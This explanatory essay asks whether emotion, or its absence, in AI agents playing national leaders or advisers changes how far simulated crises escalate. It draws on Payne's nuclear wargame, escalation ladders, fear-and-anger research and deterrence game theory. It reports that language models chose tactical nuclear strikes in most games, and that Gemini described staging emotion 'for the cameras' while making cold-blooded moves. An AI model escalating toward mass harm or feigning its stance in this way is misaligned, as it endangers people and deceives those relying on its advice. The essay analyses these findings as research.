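# Emotion in AI decision-making agents and its effect on the escalation of conflict

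## What emotion and escalation mean for an AI agent

Researchers and armed forces have begun to use AI systems as national leaders or their advisers in simulated international crises. Human leaders feel fear, anger and guilt when making such decisions. An AI system may have nothing comparable, or it may have a state that affects its choices in the same way, either built in by a developer or formed in training. Whether this difference changes how far a conflict escalates is an open question. The question drew press attention after Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a simulated nuclear crisis in which language models used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne suggested that the models may lack human fear.

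A lack of fear is only one possible explanation. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, also points to the models' training text, which includes a lot of Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He allows that human restraint may also be weaker than eighty years without nuclear use suggest. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by the technology site TechSpot, thinks the more basic problem may be that the models don't grasp what is at stake. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) lists freedom from emotion among the attractions of these models for national security work. It also lists it as a possible weakness, because a leader in a crisis often has to imagine the opponent's position, understand the non-material harms of war, and slow things down.

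### Escalation and its ladder

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues, adds the condition that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. One shell fired over a quiet border is escalation, even if the gunner thought little of it, while a hundred more shells on a front where both sides already shell each other may not be. These thresholds depend on what the parties believe, so an agent that picks actions from a menu can cross one even if nothing on the menu indicates it.

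Fighting can grow more intense, which strategists call vertical escalation. It can also spread to new places or domains, such as from the sea to cyberspace, which is called horizontal escalation. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, argues in *Back to the Brink* that horizontal escalation deserves equal attention in today's crises.

The usual picture of the vertical kind is a ladder, an ordered list of actions that runs up to all-out war. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). Payne adapted the idea into 30 options, added several ways of backing down, and gave each option a score. This is a sample from Payne's version, in Payne's terms and not Kahn's:

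| Score | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| 3 | Initial Diplomatic Pressure | Formal protests |
| 20 | Economic Pressure | Limited sanctions |
| 50 | Limited Military Probing | Border incursions |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
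| 175 | Nuclear Posturing | Tactical nuclear weapons move forward |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | A threat against major cities |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne assigned the scores for analysis, and the models saw only the verbal descriptions. The spacing between the scores is also a judgement. Payne's scale counts full nuclear war ten times as much as all-out conventional war, but another designer could have chosen a factor of a hundred. Elbaum and Panter use a scale from an earlier simulation that runs from −2, for moves such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. Average scores from the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

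For most people, the most important boundary in escalation is between all-out conventional war and the first nuclear strike. The nuclear taboo is the norm that any use of nuclear weapons is unthinkable, regardless of the expected benefits and harms. Payne thinks this norm may rest partly on gut reactions, such as those to images of Hiroshima. If so, an AI system without such reactions could describe the norm accurately from its training text and still not be restrained by it.

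RAND distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a party intensifies a conflict to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send the enemy a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a party acts intentionally but doesn't see the action as escalation, while the enemy does. Accidental escalation happens when someone bombs the wrong target or crosses a boundary by mistake, or when commanders lose control of their forces. Deterrence is the remedy for deliberate escalation, clearer statements of thresholds for inadvertent escalation, and training and discipline for accidents.

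Emotion could contribute to escalation in different ways. Anger might make a leader more willing to strike on purpose, and fear might make a leader mistake a defensive deployment for preparation for an attack. A bomb can hit the wrong building without emotion playing any part, though emotion could still affect the other side's response. Analysts disagree about how much mishaps matter. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) published the counterargument that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. If that is right, analysts should focus on leaders' decisions, which is also where emotion would have its effect.

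Runaway escalation also happens in games played by people. The Air Force asked for the RAND study after escalation got out of control in a 2004 war game, surprising both players and organisers.

### Emotion, mood, motive and appraisal

An emotion is a short-lived response to an event that someone judges to matter to their goals. It changes what they attend to, how they judge and how ready they are to act. A mood lasts longer and needs no particular event. For example, a person can be irritable all day without being angry at anyone. Affect includes emotions, moods and any other good or bad feeling. In a machine, affect means any state that plays the same part in its decisions. A motive is a lasting preference for a kind of outcome, such as power, achievement or affiliation (good relations with others), and is present even when no event triggers it.

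Psychologists often describe affect on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). These scales are too coarse here because they barely distinguish fear from anger, which are both unpleasant and activated. Appraisal distinguishes them better. It is an agent's evaluation of whether an event is good or bad for its goals, who caused the event, and whether the agent can control what happens next.

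Suppose a navy shoots down a neighbouring country's unmanned patrol aircraft. That country's president is angry because she concludes that the rival government ordered the shot, could have held its fire, and is vulnerable to retaliation. Her defence minister is afraid because he reads the same report as the start of a larger attack, whose timing he cannot predict and whose force he cannot match. Their emotions alone don't determine whether each wants to strike or talk. The minister's fear, for example, could lead him to urge a strike before the attack arrives.

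Zhao's doubt about stakes is relevant here because an appraisal requires a goal that the event could threaten. If a model treats national destruction as just another detail of the scenario, the problem arises before any emotion could, and adding fear might not fix it.

### Language models, agents and agent-based models

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. Developers adjust its settings using vast amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next. Given some text, the model produces more, and on its own it can do nothing else in a crisis.

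A language model becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a role and a situation, asks it to choose an action, carries out the choice and reports the result. A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict in which people or AI models make the decisions. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, one language model plays eight "nation agents", each with its own history and objectives. On each of 14 simulated days, the program describes the world from each nation's point of view and offers 27 possible actions. A language model then writes a summary of the consequences, which becomes the starting point for the next day.

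RAND called it "almost axiomatic" in 2008 that people escalate conflicts and weapons do not. An AI agent that itself chooses the level of escalation does not fit that claim very well.

An agent-based model is different and need not contain a language model. It simulates many individuals that follow programmed rules and interact, and the modeller observes how the group behaves. For example, a thousand simulated villagers might each have a level of fear, flee when it passes a threshold, and frighten their neighbours as they flee. A single gunshot can then empty the village, even though no rule is written for the village as a whole.

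### Five things that go by the name of emotion

"Emotion in an AI agent" can mean five things, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others without further evidence.

The simplest form of emotion in an AI agent is a coded variable. A modeller calls a number anger and writes an explicit rule for it. In a toy version, anger on the next turn equals 0.8 times anger on this turn, plus 0.2 if the rival has attacked, and the agent retaliates once anger passes 0.5. If anger starts at zero, successive attacks raise it to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and 0.590, so the agent first retaliates after the fourth attack. If the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 0.8, anger never rises above 0.4 and the agent never retaliates.

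A developer can add an instruction such as "you are furious about the attack" to the text that a language model reads, without changing the model's settings. This is a form of emotion induction, which means putting a person or a model into an emotional condition before a decision. Payne's simulation used a similar method, giving the two leaders written temperaments, one cautious and image-conscious, the other dramatic and unpredictable. A model may follow such an instruction by choosing a different action, or by choosing the same action and writing about it in angrier prose.

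Activation steering edits a language model's internal activity. As the model runs, it turns text into long lists of numbers, and steering adds a chosen direction to those numbers to push the model's behaviour one way. If researchers have found a direction that corresponds to fear, they can add it without mentioning fear in the prompt. The coded variable, the instruction and the edit are all designed affect, because a developer deliberately gives the agent the state.

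A model can learn to represent emotions without anyone intending it to. People in human writing are often frightened or angry, and a model that keeps track of their emotional state will better predict what they say and do next. Training may therefore produce an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept, before anyone uses it to steer the model.

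A displayed emotion is one that an agent shows to others, whether or not a matching state drives its choices. In Payne's simulation, Google's Gemini model wrote that it knew when it was "performing for the cameras" and when it was making a cold-blooded move. That remark is also model output, so it does not prove that the displayed emotion was calculated.

These distinctions make "an AI without emotion" an ambiguous point of comparison. An agent with no anger variable and no emotional instruction may still have learned representations of emotion that affect what it does, and Payne notes emerging research on emotional biases that models may pick up from language. As evidence of missing fear, Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) describes "little sense of horror or revulsion" in the models' reasoning. This concerns only displayed emotion and leaves open what the models' internal activity contained.

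Researchers can study emotion in AI agents without settling whether machines feel. They can set the variable, write the instruction, make the edit, measure the representation or script the display. They can then change that one thing, hold the crisis constant, and see whether the agent, or an opponent watching it, moves up or down the escalation ladder. A functional emotion is a state that influences behaviour as an emotion would, with no claim that anything is felt. Even with proof that a model experiences terror, or that it experiences nothing, a defence ministry would not know whether the model recommends a launch. Payne writes that models do not "feel" the horror of nuclear war, but the question that bears on escalation is functional. It is whether the agent contains anything that makes nuclear use less likely, as dread seems to in people.

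### Where AI enters crisis and military decisions now

The US military uses AI widely, and much of that use is clerical. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised it for memos, slides and award packages, while some doubted that it added much military value. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the department's AI users at about 1.5 million in May, up from roughly 80,000 a year before (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). That figure does not separate staff who draft memos from analysts who assess an adversary's next move.

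There is less evidence about AI use closer to military operations. Axios reports in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, but does not specify what the model did. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, Collins (2026) describes Air Force experiments in 2025 in which two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. These systems provided decision support in exercises, which is quite different from advising a president on how to answer a nuclear threat.

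AI comes closest to playing a leader in wargames, and much of the news there is about plans. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that US Marines and other service members were due to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and that a language model would help them review the games afterwards. The Air Force asked industry in November 2025 for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame and can play each other or people.

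Links to nuclear command are more speculative. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control relies on AI to interpret incoming information and aims to include nuclear command, control and communications. They expect the most advanced commercial models to augment such military tools, but their forecast does not involve giving a model launch authority. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, though he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that the main effect is on how people think about escalation and risk. On that view, an agent's emotion, functional or displayed, could matter through the advice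 the agent gives, even if it never makes a decision itself.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force department's studies and analysis division, came close to asking for designed affect on 30 November 2026. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported him saying that AI might help wargames capture the fog of war "if you can build personas of commanders and operators". He did not mention emotion, but a convincing persona of a commander under fire would need to reflect how fear and anger affect commanders, which has to be learned from research on people.

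## How fear, anger and their absence affect human decisions in a crisis

The best-known experiments on emotion and risk compare frightened people with angry people. An agent without emotion would be neither, so calm people, or people with brain injuries that impair emotion, make a more useful comparison. Researchers have studied both groups, but almost never making decisions about war.

### Fear, anger and the estimate of risk

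Angry people tend to feel certain and in control, while frightened people tend to feel neither. The American psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that these feelings affect a person's next judgement, even on an unrelated matter. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they reported that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and made cautious choices, while angry people were optimistic and made riskier ones. The angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

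The first study, with 75 participants, used a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Both save 200 on average, so anyone who prefers the gamble is seeking risk. In the second study, 601 students judged how likely good and bad events were to happen to them, compared with their peers. The third study, with 118 people, found that the effects of fear and anger differed most when it was unclear how predictable or controllable an event was.

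Only some of these results have been replicated. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three studies with 780 Americans online. They again found the predicted pattern for optimism overall, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for the choice between the two disease programmes. Those two exceptions matter because a leader in a crisis faces mostly negative events and has to make choices as well as estimate risks. The study's journal-independent peer review was titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024).

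The evidence is also more straightforward for fear than for anger. In Lu and colleagues' raw data, fearful people were less optimistic (a correlation of −0.39), but angry people were also slightly less optimistic (−0.15). Angry people also tended to be fearful (0.54), so a positive link between anger and optimism can appear only once a regression separates anger from the other emotions. All of these findings concern people's lasting dispositions; the replication left out Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, in which they induced the emotions.

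*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 results from 9,544 people, some with induced fear and some with naturally high or low fear. On average, more fear went with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk. The correlation was 0.22, so fear accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between people (0.22 squared). Individual correlations ranged from −0.52, where frightened people took more risk, to 0.84.

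The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.25 when experimenters compared frightened people with people in a neutral state, and 0.13 when they compared them with angry people. If anger made people bolder than calm does, the second correlation should have been larger. The difference was not statistically significant, so it neither refutes nor supports Lerner and Keltner's findings. The comparison with neutral people is the relevant one for an agent without emotion, and it suggests that people without fear are somewhat bolder.

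There are several reasons not to apply that figure directly to a president. Wake and colleagues deliberately covered fear that had nothing to do with the choice, as when a volunteer watches a frightening film clip and then picks a gamble. Only five of the results came from choices framed as losses, and their average was close to zero (−0.05). Studies that produced larger differences in fear did not find larger differences in caution, so there is no basis for assuming that each increase in fear adds a fixed amount of restraint.

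Taking a risk can also mean cooperating rather than escalating. In some two-person games that Wake and colleagues discuss, players could secure a safe sum of money only by giving up on cooperation. Frightened players took more risk in these games than angry ones, so they were more willing to rely on their partner to cooperate. A leader who trusts a rival to hold fire takes a similar risk.

### What Americans wanted after 11 September 2001

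Lerner and colleagues tested the theory on a national sample after the attacks of 11 September. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, they surveyed people through internet-connected televisions nine days after the attacks and again eight weeks later. In the second survey, half the participants saw news material chosen to frighten them and half saw material chosen to anger them.

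*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports results from 973 people aged 13 to 88. Fear raised their estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, and anger lowered both. Angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people did, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). But the study compared fear with anger and had no calm group, so it cannot show what people feeling neither emotion would have wanted.

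Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. Anger may not affect everyone's choices in the same way. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment in which anger made men, but not women, more likely to choose a risky payoff over a guaranteed one.

A telephone survey from the same period comes closer to the case of a threat without fear. *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) measured belief that another attack was likely separately from anxiety about it. The highly anxious minority was less supportive of military action, while people who saw a serious threat but were not very anxious tended to want retaliation. An AI system that registers a threat without anything like anxiety would resemble this hawkish group. The survey can't establish that a lack of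 anxiety made anyone hawkish, because people's existing trust in military force may have made them less anxious.

### Bargaining when power is shifting

Calm reasoning can lead to war. When a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, its declining rival prefers to fight early. Political scientists call this a "commitment problem."

Suppose a declining state and its rival divide 100 units of revenue this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war now would take all 200. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance next year, and fighting costs it 10 units. War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units to it. If it waits, the rival can hand over all 100 units this year, but next year will offer only what a war would then be worth to the declining state, 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Peace is worth at most 120 units, so the declining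 state attacks.

In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), Jonathan Renshon, Julia Lee and Dustin Tingley had volunteers play bargaining games in which an opponent could grow stronger over time. They measured emotional arousal by skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Players rejected offers when they expected the opponent to grow stronger. But when the coming shift in power was large, aroused players were worse at reasoning ahead and so less likely to reject offers for this reason. If leaders behave the same way, an agent that always reasons ahead would start more preventive wars than an agitated human would. The experiment involved small sums of money, and skin conductance can't distinguish fear from anger.

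Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), start from the premise that two fully rational leaders who reason ahead would never knowingly choose mutual destruction, so the danger in a nuclear standoff must have another source. Strategists usually point to accidents. Pauly and McDermott add human psychology, because leaders under extreme stress may lose control of themselves or their subordinates. Their article makes a theoretical argument with historical examples and does not measure how often this happens.

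### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first, many of his advisers favoured an air strike. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

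The psychologist James Blight argues in *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1990) that fear helped to produce this outcome. Drawing on participants' testimony, he describes leaders who came to fear losing control of events, and who learned from that fear how little they could predict. The events of 27 October fit his account. A Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held back.

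Emotion had a different effect aboard a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo, which American ships were trying to force to the surface the same day by dropping small explosive charges. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted and furious captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down. Other veterans dispute parts of this story. Some dangers did not depend on emotion. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* mentions an American intercontinental missile test in California that went ahead at the height of the crisis.

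Historians can't separate the effects of fear from those of calculation using the Cuban missile crisis alone. Kennedy had good reasons to avoid nuclear war, and a calm leader might have found them just as persuasive. There was no otherwise identical crisis with unafraid leaders to compare it with. Much of the testimony also comes from people looking back on a crisis that ended well, and few of them would have survived to give it if fear had led to a launch.

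### Psychic numbing

Even when dread restrains a leader, it is a poor guide to how many people would die. The psychologist Paul Slovic writes about psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in step with the number of victims. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then asked them for donations to fight hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one named girl, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions, and $1.43 after reading both.

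In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to spare the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% said they would. Support did not fall significantly when the researchers raised the number of Iranian civilian deaths in the scenario from 100,000 to 2 million. People who actually had to give the order might feel differently than survey respondents.

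A machine could treat 2 million deaths as twenty times as bad as 100,000 if its objective counted every death equally, but someone would have to include all those deaths at full weight, including the enemy's. Such a machine would also recommend a nuclear strike whenever it calculated that one would give a better total, which the nuclear taboo rules out. The taboo depends only on a strong reaction to the first bomb, and psychic numbing, in which people respond less to each additional death as the toll rises, doesn't remove that reaction.

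### People with impaired emotion

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex provide the closest natural test of how people decide without emotion. This region, low in the front of the brain, helps connect emotion with choice. People who injure it as adults often keep their intelligence and memory but make disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships.

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues developed the Iowa Gambling Task to study this problem. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, who run the game on language models, set out its rules. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ:

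| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Result over ten cards in the standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare, large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | +$250 |

The score is the number of cards a player draws from the good decks (C and D) minus the number from the bad decks. A player who draws 70 cards from the good decks and 30 from the bad ones scores 40.

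In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients who had prefrontal brain damage, using a card gambling game. The healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, and they moved to the good decks before they could explain why. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing badly, even the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad. Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily signals learned from past outcomes steer people away from bad options.

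Critics have offered simpler explanations. In a 2004 replication with more detailed questions, Tiago Maia and James McClelland found that healthy players usually knew which decks were good by the time they chose them. The sweating may therefore accompany knowledge instead of guiding the choice, a revision that Ho and colleagues also report. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out in 2005 that the bad decks look best at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked best at first, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy people did. The patients' problem may have been difficulty changing course after bad results, which would be a serious flaw in a crisis leader, rather than a lack of feeling.

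Losing some emotional response can even improve decisions. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Baba Shiv and colleagues gave players $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so betting every time was the best policy. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84% of rounds and finished with $25.70 on average. Healthy players, who became cautious after losing, bet in 58% and finished with $22.80. Unlike a nuclear exchange, a loss in this game didn't make the next bet worse and could be offset by wins in other rounds.

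In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but healthy people often reject insulting ones. Someone known to do so may receive better offers, which is one way anger can be useful. In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) found that seven patients with this damage rejected more of the unfair offers than healthy people did. This suggests that the injury doesn't simply remove emotion, which should have led the patients to accept more of them.

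Koenigs and Tranel think the damage impaired the patients' control of anger but left the anger itself intact. In 2009, Laura Moretti and colleagues found that similar patients rejected unusually many offers when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but not when the cash lay in front of them. Another possible explanation, then, is that the patients had trouble valuing a reward they could not see.

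These patients are therefore an imperfect model of a machine. They lost some emotional responses but kept others, including anger. Their injuries also affect how they learn and how they value future rewards, and the studies are very small. The patients also learned their values while growing up with working emotions. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Unlike most patients injured as adults, these two reasoned poorly about moral and social situations. An AI system has had no childhood with working emotions, but it has learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who had one.

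### The case for removing emotion

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the best-known case for emotionless decision-makers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He holds that emotion causes some of the wrongful violence in war. He cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. He also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Under stress, the crew interpreted the evidence as the attack they expected, even though their instruments showed the aircraft climbing.

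Arkin then assumes that a robot would feel no anger or panic and would have no need to protect itself. It could wait for better information, even if waiting led to its destruction. He can conclude that the robot would behave better than a soldier only if he also assumes that it would reliably recognise civilians and apply the laws of war. He presents this as a research goal, and has also proposed giving robots a form of guilt.

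Applied to national leaders, the argument would be that anger makes them retaliate, panic makes them strike first, and exhaustion makes them misread warnings, so a leader or adviser without these states would escalate less. The point about exhaustion is the strongest, because computers do not get tired, whether or not they have anything like emotion.

A robot that doesn't fear destruction can hold its fire while someone shoots at it, but a national leader without that fear lacks one of the main reasons not to start a nuclear war. If a designer writes the country's survival into a machine's objective, the machine gains that reason for restraint, but it also gains a reason to strike first when it calculates that waiting is more dangerous. Removing anger doesn't remove the reason to strike first, as the commitment problem shows.

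### The case against removing emotion

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that replacing human empathy, intuition and critical thinking with AI would be fundamentally destabilising. He reasons that commanders rely on these abilities when information is incomplete, and that machines lack them and will pursue fixed goals relentlessly. He thinks the central risk may be that AI acts with confidence in situations that call for caution. Anger also comes with a sense of certainty, so on this view a machine could be as confident as an angry person without feeling anger.

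Payne argues in *I, Warbot* (2021) that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human strategic judgement, and that this is "for better and for worse". Johnson concedes that AI might avoid some human failings in wartime, such as continuing a failing effort because of what has already been put into it, misjudging risk and going along with the group.

Defenders of emotionless machines can answer that a decision-maker needs to know what an opponent feels, but does not need to feel it too. A system that correctly predicts that a blockade will frighten a rival into striking has the part of empathy that matters for that decision. Intuition may be replaceable as well. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. He later spoke of a gut feeling, but he also reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles. A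 programmer could write that rule into a system, but only if someone had thought of it before the alarm.

Much of Johnson's concern is about the people who use the machine. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking it. Putting a human in the loop does not reliably prevent this, because people make less effort when they share a task, whether with a colleague or a machine. They may also come to treat an AI system as an authority and follow its advice even when the evidence contradicts it. These effects don't depend on whether the system has emotions, so officers could defer just as readily to one that expressed fear and urged caution.

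## How anger and fear change the value of a threat

Emotion also affects how opponents treat a leader. If a rival expects a leader to lash out when provoked, the rival may hold back, and the leader never has to act on the anger. A calm machine in the leader's place might judge the situation better but still face more challenges from rivals.

### Why anger can make a threat believable

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it. Once an opponent has ignored the threat, a calculating leader has little reason to go through with it, so an opponent who understands this can safely ignore it. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was commitment, which means deliberately giving up the freedom to back down. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) illustrates this with a general who burns the bridges behind his own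 army. The enemy can see that the army cannot retreat, and may retreat rather than fight.

Losing one's temper can also make a threat more credible. A house seller who is too angry to think about money might really turn down a reasonable offer, so the buyer may pay more. Strategists call this the "rationality of irrationality", meaning that a person can gain by being, or seeming to be, someone who won't weigh the consequences when deciding.

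The economists Jack Hirshleifer (*On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, 1987) and Robert Frank (*Passions Within Reason*, 1988) took the idea further and argued that emotions exist partly to make commitments believable. In one of Frank's examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase. A day in court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so an owner who cared only about money would let the thief keep the briefcase. If the thief knows the owner would be furious and go to court anyway, he leaves it alone. Guilt can make promises believable too, because people will trust someone who would feel bad about cheating them.

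Frank thought that natural selection had favoured these passions. No AI system has that evolutionary history, but one could acquire similar passions from human text, or from a designer who writes retaliation into its objective.

In standard game theory, a spoken threat doesn't matter if carrying it out wouldn't benefit whoever made it. *Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which such a threat can matter a great deal, because it interacts with beliefs and emotions. For example, a leader who has publicly demanded a withdrawal may come to expect one, and may be angrier when it doesn't happen than if he had said nothing.

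### A game with an angry defender

Suppose a challenger is deciding whether to seize a disputed island. It gets 0 if it stays out, 2 if the defender yields and −4 if the defender fights. The defender gets −2 for yielding and −3 for fighting. A defender without emotion therefore yields, and a challenger that knows this seizes the island.

Now suppose some defenders are angry, which makes fighting back worth an extra 1.5 to them. Fighting is then worth −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, which is better than −2, so they fight. The challenger can't tell which type of defender it faces, but thinks the chance of an angry one is *p*. Its expected gain from a challenge is 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 2 − 6*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 1/3.

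| Chance that the defender is angry (*p*) | Challenger's expected gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Challenge, and the defender yields without a war |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Challenge, with war in 20% of cases |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | No challenge |

If a small share of defenders are angry, wars happen that would not happen if all defenders were calm. The risk of war rises until that share, *p*, reaches a third, and then falls to zero because anger is common enough to deter challengers. If challengers could see who was angry, they would challenge only calm defenders, who yield, and there would be no war at any value of *p*.

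Anger benefits the defender materially only by deterring challenges. If a challenge comes, an angry defender loses 3 in the fight instead of 2, and gains only the satisfaction of hitting back. Anger in the challenger makes war more likely. If the challenger also gets an extra 1.5 from fighting, its limit rises from 33% to 44%. At *p* = 0.4, a challenger that would have held back now challenges, and 40% of those challenges lead to war.

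Fear, by contrast, makes the challenger more cautious. Suppose dread raises its loss from war from 4 to 8. Its expected gain is now 2 − 10*p*, so it stays out once the probability of war, *p*, reaches 0.2. At *p* = 0.25, an unafraid challenger expects to gain 0.5 and goes ahead, while a frightened one expects to lose 0.5 and stays out. A machine without fear would behave like the unafraid challenger unless its designer set its loss from war at 8.

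The same fear would weaken a defender. With an extra loss of 4, even an angry defender gets −5.5 from fighting and prefers to yield, so a challenger who knows about the fear can take the island at no risk.

### Raising the risk, and seeming mad

A threat to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because the country making it would probably be destroyed too. Schelling's alternative was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader raises the risk of a disaster that nobody would choose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two climbers tied together in *Out of the Loop*. One climber has good reason not to believe the other's threat to jump, but may give in if the other moves closer to the edge, where a fatal slip is more likely.

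Fear of war reduces how much of this risk a leader will accept. Suppose a leader rates the harm of backing down at 2 and the harm of nuclear war at 100. The leader should then tolerate up to a 2% chance of war, since 2% of 100 is 2. If fear makes the leader rate the harm of war at 200, the limit falls to 1%. A frightened leader facing an unafraid one would give in when the risk reached 1%, while two unafraid leaders might push it to 2% before either gave in.

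A leader can also try to look irrational. In *Emotions*, the economist Jason Collins quotes President Richard Nixon calling this his "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam. Soviet policy did not visibly change. Google's Gemini model similarly tried to be unpredictable in Payne's simulation.

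Evidence that this works is mixed. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders with and without reputations for madness. She found that the reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general, and helped in crisis bargaining only under some conditions. One reason may be that a threat also contains a promise to do no harm if the other side complies. In the island game, staying out is worth 0 only if the defender then leaves the challenger alone, and a mad defender might attack anyway.

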